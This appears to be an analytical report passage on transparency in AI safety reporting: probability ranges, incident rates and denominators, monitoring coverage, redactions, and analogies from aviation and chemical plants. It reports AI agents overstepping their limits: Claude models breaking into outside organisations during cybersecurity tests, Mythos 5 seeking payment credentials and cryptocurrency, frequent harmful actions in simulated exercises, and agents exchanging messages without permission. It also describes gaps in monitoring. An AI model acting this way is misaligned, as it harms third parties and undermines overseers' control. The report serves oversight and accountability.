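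*Towards a Common Standard for Evaluating Frontier AI Safeguards Against Biological Misuse*, a technical report from the research organisation GovAI, recommends that companies use shared tests and judge their safeguards separately for each major way they offer a model. It also recommends measuring how well a model performs after someone has bypassed its safeguards, which is useful because the bypass may also make the model's answers worse.

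### Numbers beside the words

Even with all this evidence, a reader can't check a verdict of "low" without knowing what "low" means. In June 2026 Anthropic judged that Mythos 5 had not crossed its threshold for novel weapons, but called this "a much less clear judgment" than for earlier models. That could mean its confidence had fallen from 95% to 90%, or to 60%. Anthropic also thought that, without safeguards, the model could significantly help well-resourced attackers, which is close to the wording of the threshold it had replaced a few weeks earlier.

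When Stelling and colleagues graded safety frameworks, all twelve companies scored below 25% on defining how much risk they would tolerate. Many used words such as "severe" or "acceptable" without saying how to measure them. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) urges Anthropic to replace its verbal thresholds with numerical ones tied to risk.

There are serious arguments against giving a numerical probability of an AI catastrophe. Without failure data, the number would be mostly guesswork, but a figure such as 0.3% looks like a measurement, and journalists would quote it without the reasoning behind it. Rasmussen's reactor study conveyed this kind of false precision. A company that expected to be held to a number might also choose whichever one was easiest to defend.

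But these are mainly arguments against single numbers, and a company can give a range as wide as its uncertainty requires. Anthropic's range for novel weapons spans a factor of 400, which is too wide to be mistaken for a measurement. Readers can still learn from it that the company can't rule out a 2% chance per decade, which they couldn't learn from the word "low". Both the range and the word involve guesswork, but readers can see it more easily in the range.

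Companies should publish a probability range beside each verdict word and say which parts rest on counts and which on judgement. They could also define each word once and keep to that definition, as the United Nations' climate panel does when it uses "very unlikely" for a probability of at most 10%. Forecasts of events more frequent than catastrophes would let readers check a company's judgement within months. For example, a company could estimate the chance that someone finds a jailbreak that works on most questions about dangerous biology before its next report. A bad record on such forecasts would be a good reason to doubt the company's estimate for catastrophes, though a good record wouldn't prove that estimate right.

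### Cotra's case for open evidence

All these disclosures would help readers check claims that companies already make. Cotra argued in September 2026 that the bigger need, at least for the risk of losing control of AI, is much more concrete evidence, and that companies and outside investigators should publish as much of it as they can. Readers would still have to trust that investigators weren't lying, but they wouldn't have to trust their judgement on difficult questions. She expects three benefits:

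- Companies would learn from each other. Legal and social barriers make it hard for rivals to share details privately, so they mostly learn from published work, which is rarely detailed enough to copy.
- Scientists outside the companies could help to set safety standards. They would suffer from a catastrophe like everyone else but have much less to gain from fast progress.
- Outsiders could judge the evaluators. If an evaluator publishes only a verdict, nobody can tell a careful investigation from a friendly one.

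The first benefit has some support, since Anthropic found its own agents' break-ins only after OpenAI had disclosed the attack on Hugging Face. The third would give evaluators less reason to go easy on a client, because a softened report would be easier to expose.

But publishing everything would make some of the evidence unreliable. If test questions become public, developers can train on them, deliberately or not, and the scores no longer reliably show what a model can do. SecureBio withholds the solutions to its private tests from companies and reports only overall scores, so that they can't train a model to pass particular tasks. Publishing the method, the results and one typical question would give readers most of what they need without compromising the test.

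Cotra accepts that investigators can't publish everything. When she and her colleagues investigated OpenAI's agents, they described their methods but not their prompts or code. She thinks a careful reader of that report could interpret the evidence about as well as she can. Readers of METR's October assessment couldn't do the same because of Anthropic's redactions.

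## Incident data, and what may be kept secret

Readers can judge a company's forecasts only by comparing them with what happens afterwards, so even all of its test results wouldn't show whether the forecasts are any good. In February 2026, for example, Anthropic expected outages of its biological filters to be rare. Its tests of the filters gave no reason to doubt this, but the filters had already been off on its contractors' platforms for nine months.

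Catastrophes are too rare for such comparisons, so companies would have to report the smaller failures that could lead to one. The table lists what readers would need and what Anthropic has disclosed about Claude's break-ins at other organisations during cybersecurity tests.

| What to publish | Why readers need it | Claude's break-ins |
|---|---|---|
| Incidents and near misses, by type | A total that mixes blocked attempts with successful attacks means little | Four incidents, involving seven test runs |
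| Exposure denominator (the number of runs, uses or hours in which an incident could have happened) | It turns a count into a rate | 141,006 runs at first, then about 481 million transcripts |
| How the company found them | It shows whether routine monitoring works | Searches that followed OpenAI's disclosure, and preparation for METR's investigation |
| Time to detection | A long delay means that recent counts are probably too low | About three months for the earliest of the first three, and about seven for the fourth |
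| Time to repair | Harm can continue until then | Stopped its cybersecurity tests the day the search began, and started telling victims four days later |
| Corrections to earlier assessments | They show how often the company has been wrong | Withdrew its first explanation of Claude's behaviour |

### Three incidents in 141,006 runs

In July, Anthropic published both a count and a denominator, which is enough to calculate a rate:

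Rate = 3 ÷ 141,006 = 2.1 incidents per 100,000 runs

With only three incidents, the 95% interval is wide, roughly 0.4 to 6.2 per 100,000. A search of this size would have about a 2.5% chance of finding three or more incidents if the true rate were 0.4, and about the same chance of finding three or fewer if it were 6.2.

Counting runs instead of incidents doubles the rate to 4.3 per 100,000, because one incident involved four runs. But those four were attempts at the same exercise and attacked the same company, so they are closer to one failure than to four.

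With numbers this small, readers couldn't tell whether Anthropic had fixed the problem. If Anthropic halved the rate, the next 141,006 runs would produce 1.5 incidents on average, and there would still be a 19% chance of three or more. Near misses should be more common, so they would show a change sooner. A near miss here might be a run in which Claude reached the internet and stopped on its own, or one in which a monitor blocked the attack.

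### Why the rate can't yet be interpreted

A rate of 2.1 per 100,000 could come from a very safe model or a very dangerous one, depending on what the 141,006 runs were like. In a letter on 2 September, Casar listed this among the questions Anthropic had failed to answer fully. The company has since answered some of them, mainly in its September assessment of the incidents.

| Casar's question | What Anthropic has disclosed |
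|---|---|
| Are the three incidents the only ones? | No. It found a fourth, from January, but no others as severe |
| Which period, models and types of test do the 141,006 runs cover? | They were cybersecurity tests in which it believed Claude could have reached the internet. It named the models behind the four incidents, but its summary has no breakdown of the runs |
| How did a model try to obtain money? | Mythos 5 tried to use credentials for payment services and looked for cryptocurrency to pay for a phone number. It failed |
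| How often in the past year did a model used inside the company act outside its permitted environment? | Its summary gives no total |
| Will it release the logs? | It published the transcript of the worst incident. In July it said it was holding back the others to protect the victims |

The missing breakdown matters because the runs behind the incidents were unusual. Each involved roughly 10 to 34 hours of active work, and all came from exercises built by one outside partner, Irregular. If, hypothetically, Irregular had supplied only 5,000 of the 141,006 runs, the rate for its exercises would be 60 per 100,000. METR may be able to provide the breakdown, because its agreement with Anthropic gives it access to transcripts outside the period of the incidents.

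The choice of denominator matters even more in Anthropic's second search, which found four incidents in 481 million transcripts. That is 0.0008 per 100,000, about 2,500 times lower than the first rate. Both rates are calculated correctly, but Claude probably had no opportunity to attack anyone in most of the 481 million transcripts. A company that picked its denominator after seeing the results could make almost any record look good.

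Neither rate measures how likely Claude is to attack when it has the opportunity. Anthropic tested this with a simulated exercise that had no solution within the permitted limits. Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action in roughly 80% of attempts, and two newer models, Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1, did so in roughly 30%. Anthropic is unsure how well these results carry over to the real world. Still, the results suggest that the incidents were rare mainly because such situations were rare, so the rate could rise sharply if models met them more often.

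The count of incidents is uncertain too, because it includes only those Anthropic found. The first search missed a whole set of transcripts. The second flagged 9.2 million transcripts for Claude to review and found all four known incidents again. This is encouraging, but a search that caught only half of such incidents would still have a 6% chance (0.5⁴) of catching all four.

Routine monitoring covered much less. According to Mowshowitz, the August risk report put the sampling rate at 25% for potentially consequential actions by the most common coding agents, and at 0.2% for some other internal use of tools. If 100 separate incidents had occurred in traffic sampled at 0.2%, the chance of sampling none of them would have been 82%. Anthropic has since extended its monitoring to most other internal use of agents. It may therefore report more incidents next year even if its models behave better,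 and readers will need the coverage figures to understand why.

Reporting rules also give companies a reason not to look for incidents. The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models* points out that companies are legally required to report an incident only once they know about it, and that finding out can be very expensive. If companies had to publish how hard they searched alongside what they found, readers could tell a safe company from one that had barely looked.

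### What transparency and misuse reports count

AI companies already publish large numbers about misuse, but these mostly measure enforcement. For example, Anthropic's total of 11.4 million bans in the first half of 2026 doesn't separate people who broke its usage policy or commercial terms from people who used Claude in an unsupported country.

The number of banned accounts can rise while abuse falls. Suppose abusers open 1,000 accounts in one half-year and the company catches 10% of them. In the next half-year, they open 500 and the company catches 50%. Bans rise from 100 to 250, even though abusers opened half as many accounts and the number of undetected accounts fell from 900 to 250.

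The appeal figures are a little more informative. Users appealed about 3.5% of the bans, and Anthropic reversed about 11% of those it reviewed on appeal. If the other bans were wrong equally often, the company would have wrongly banned about 1.2 million accounts. The real number is probably lower, since people have more reason to appeal if they did nothing wrong, but the published figures can't show by how much.

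Of the 15,079 reports of child sexual abuse that Anthropic sent to the American clearing house, about 84% came from software that recognises copies of known abuse images, and another 2,018 from a classifier that looks for new ones. Only 193 concerned other abuse such as grooming or trafficking. So the total mostly reflects how many illegal images people uploaded and Anthropic recognised. Those reports may help the police protect children, but they don't show how often Claude helped someone harm a child.

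Misuse reports describe harm much more directly. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) covers operations the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026. In one, a group that Anthropic links to Russian espionage targeted more than 20 organisations, mainly in Ukraine and elsewhere in Europe. In another, criminals broke into a software company and took data belonging to about 200 of its customers.

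Anthropic picked these cases because they were notable and new, and says they aren't typical, so readers can't use them to estimate how common such attacks are. It found no attacks of this kind that used Fable or Mythos, its most capable models. That may mean their safeguards work, but the finding also depends on how well Anthropic can detect attacks. The company could make future editions more useful by counting every operation above a set level of harm and reporting how long each lasted before Anthropic stepped in.

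### How aviation learns from near misses

In December 1974 a TWA crew approaching Washington misunderstood an instruction from air traffic control and flew into a mountain in Virginia, killing all 92 people on board. Six weeks earlier, a United Airlines crew had misunderstood the same kind of instruction and narrowly missed the same mountain. United had warned its own pilots, but the warning did not reach the TWA crew.

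The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which regulates American aviation, responded by inviting pilots to report their mistakes. Many were reluctant to confess to an agency that could punish them, so in 1976 NASA, which has no power over pilots, took over collecting the reports. It removes names and other identifying details before publishing anything. The FAA normally waives the penalty for an unintentional violation if the pilot reported it within ten days, but not for accidents or crimes. NASA now receives about 100,000 reports a year from pilots, air traffic controllers, mechanics and others.

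These reports help investigators discover hazards but can't show how common those hazards are, because nobody knows what share of mistakes people report. NASA warns against using them that way. To measure rates, investigators need records that don't depend on people admitting mistakes.

Near-miss records prevent accidents only if someone is responsible for reading them and able to act on them. Such records existed at Washington's Reagan airport before an army helicopter and an airliner collided there in January 2025, killing 67 people. The National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates American air accidents, then examined 944,179 commercial flights from roughly the previous three years. It counted 85 occasions when a helicopter and an airliner came within 1,500 feet of each other horizontally and 200 feet vertically, or nine per 100,000 flights. The data could have given a clear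 warning, but the FAA had not acted on it before the collision.

AI companies could set up something like NASA's system fairly cheaply. OpenAI's staff saw agents exchanging messages without permission in late May 2026, almost two months before the company's public disclosure prompted Anthropic to search its own records. An anonymous warning in early June might have started that search sooner. Anonymity would be harder to protect, though, because only a few companies run such tests, so rivals could often guess the source of a report. The system would also need a second source of data to measure how often incidents happen, such as automatic logs of every attempt to leave a test environment.

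### Redactions in Anthropic's reports

NASA hides who made a mistake but publishes a description of the hazard. AI companies often have good reasons to withhold that description too. Exact details of a gap in a filter could help someone make a weapon, and details of training methods could help a rival.

A misbehaving model could also learn from what a company publishes. The public version of *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* omits weaknesses in the company's monitoring to keep them out of search indexes and training data. The precaution seems sensible, because when Anthropic asked several models, including Mythos 5 and Model 2, to guess its most important weaknesses, none named the ones it had withheld.

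The facts that would help an attacker are often also the most embarrassing to the company. A METR employee found new vulnerabilities in Anthropic's monitoring, and Mowshowitz points out the worrying detail that, according to Anthropic, none was as severe as the ones it already knew about. So the worst known weaknesses are among those the public can't see, and outsiders can't judge whether Anthropic is fixing them quickly enough.

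Anthropic's policy gives four reasons for redacting a risk report: legal obligations, intellectual property, public safety and personal privacy. It allows for others too. The company promises to disclose that each redaction exists and to try to justify it briefly, though it warns that many justifications will be "very high-level". The policy also sets out who sees more than the public does:

| Reader | Version |
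|---|---|
| At least 200 employees | The complete final report |
| All other staff with regular clearance | Minimal redactions |
| Outside reviewers, if there are any | Everything except what Anthropic must withhold to obey the law or protect its legal rights |
| The public | Redacted, with each redaction disclosed |

Showing the full report to 200 employees is a safeguard, because a serious falsehood would be hard to hide from that many people and the policy lets them report violations anonymously. But they work for the company and what they read is confidential, so the public may never hear about it if they disagree with the report.

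Outside reviewers are better placed to assess redactions, and Anthropic asks them to judge whether its own are reasonable. In the 2025 pilot, METR compared the two versions and confirmed that the public one accurately marked what was missing. METR also asked for a summary of some redacted evidence about how much more capable the newer models were. Anthropic then told readers what kind of evidence it had given METR but kept the figures secret.

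The policy doesn't guarantee such a check. Anthropic must arrange an outside review, which may be private, if its Long-Term Benefit Trust requests one. Otherwise, it must arrange one only when a report covers a "highly capable" model and is "significantly redacted", meaning that someone with only the public version couldn't meaningfully assess whether they agree with its conclusions. Anthropic's leaders, its board or the Trust decide whether a report is significantly redacted. Anthropic judged that no model in the August report was highly capable, and the Trust had not requested a review, so the policy didn't require one, however much the company had redacted.

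### The incident that Anthropic removed

Readers can't evaluate some redactions, such as the complete removal of an incident from the August report. Mythos 5 criticised this removal. The Next Web reports that the model thought Anthropic could have published an abstract version, and called the public record "poorer for its absence". Anthropic said it would have addressed two criticisms further if it had had more time, but this was not one of them.

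Mythos 5 spent 24 minutes on its review and may not have understood every legal or security reason for the redaction. But Anthropic could have given an abstract version, saying roughly when the incident happened, whether it affected anyone outside the company, how severe it was, how long staff took to notice it and whether they had fixed the cause. It is hard to think of an incident where all five facts would be dangerous to disclose.

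Readers know about this incident because Anthropic published the criticism. Mowshowitz worries about what else might be missing, since Anthropic called the failures it disclosed a "representative sample". Without the total number of failures, readers can't tell whether Anthropic disclosed most of them or a small fraction.

A redaction mark also shows only that someone wrote a passage and then removed it. Anthropic's February report should have covered the contractors' platforms, but nobody had thought to include them, so no mark showed the omission.

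### Chemical plants and supervised reading rooms

American regulators faced a similar conflict between openness and security in 1999. Around 15,000 plants that held large amounts of dangerous chemicals had to send accident plans to the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA). Each plan included a worst-case scenario, which estimated how far a toxic cloud or explosion could reach and how many people lived within that distance.

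The EPA had intended to put the plans online. The FBI and the chemical industry warned that terrorists could search the scenarios for the deadliest targets, and Congress restricted access that August. Rules issued the following year required at least 50 federal reading rooms, where anyone who shows identification can read the scenarios on paper. Visitors may take notes but may not make copies. They may see the scenarios for up to ten plants a month, plus those for plants near where they live or work.

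At ten a month, reading all 15,000 would take 125 years. The limit makes it much harder for terrorists to rank targets, but it also makes it hard for journalists to find out which companies put the most people at risk. Congress partly dealt with this by giving qualified researchers separate access. The EPA also planned a service that would let people check whether an address was within reach of an accident, which would answer most residents' main question without revealing the scenarios.

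The restriction covered the worst-case scenarios but not each plant's record of accidents over the previous five years. AI companies could make the same distinction. A detailed account of how someone could use a model to make a weapon should stay secret, but companies could publish how many days their filters were off last year, because that number is of little use to an attacker once the filters are back on.

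Reading rooms might also suit some of the evidence that AI companies now redact. Qualified researchers could examine it under supervision, without copying it, and publish their conclusions. Companies would want to exclude anyone who works for a rival. Reading rooms would be slower than open publication, but more than one group could check a judgement such as METR's October estimate of how fast Anthropic is progressing.

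### Who should see what

Combining these ideas would give the public, auditors and regulators different levels of access:

| Information | Public | Auditors | Regulators |
|---|---|---|---|
| Incident and near-miss counts, exposure, detection and repair times | All of it, every quarter | The raw logs behind the figures | The raw logs on request |
| Individual incidents | A short abstract of each serious one | Full transcripts and interviews with staff | A full account of each serious one |
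| Weaknesses not yet fixed | How many, how severe and how long known | Full details | Full details of any that endanger the public |
| Trade secrets, such as training methods | Which conclusions depend on them | Whatever they need to check those conclusions | The same, on request |
| Details that could help someone make a weapon | That they exist, and who has checked them | Specialists with security clearance only | Specialists with security clearance only |

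The public would still need to know when a company had withheld something. Marking each redaction where it occurs is a good start, and Anthropic's February report did this even for a whole appendix, which appears in the table of contents as "[Appendix redacted]". Companies could add several other signals:

- **Numbered incidents.** Staff give each incident the next number when they first record it. If the public list goes from 41 to 43, readers know that 42 exists.
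- **A review date.** Each redaction has a date by which the company will publish the passage or explain why it is still sensitive. A weakness that was dangerous to reveal in August may be harmless once the company has fixed it.
- **An auditor's statement.** Someone who has read the full version says whether the missing material would make a reader more worried. METR already considers whether redactions affect its disagreements with Anthropic.
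- **A digital fingerprint.** The company publishes a cryptographic hash of the full report, a short code that changes if anyone alters even one character. If the full text comes out later, anyone can check that the company hasn't rewritten it.

None of these would reveal an incident that the company never recorded. To catch such omissions, auditors would have to search for incidents themselves and compare the results with the company's list. If the list omitted one incident in ten, an auditor who found 20 incidents at random would have an 88% chance (1 − 0.9²⁰) of finding at least one that was missing.

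The auditor would have to search the raw transcripts, not just the cases the company's systems had flagged. On Anthropic's contractor platforms, the logging and the filters were both off, so a list of flagged exchanges would have been empty for eleven months.
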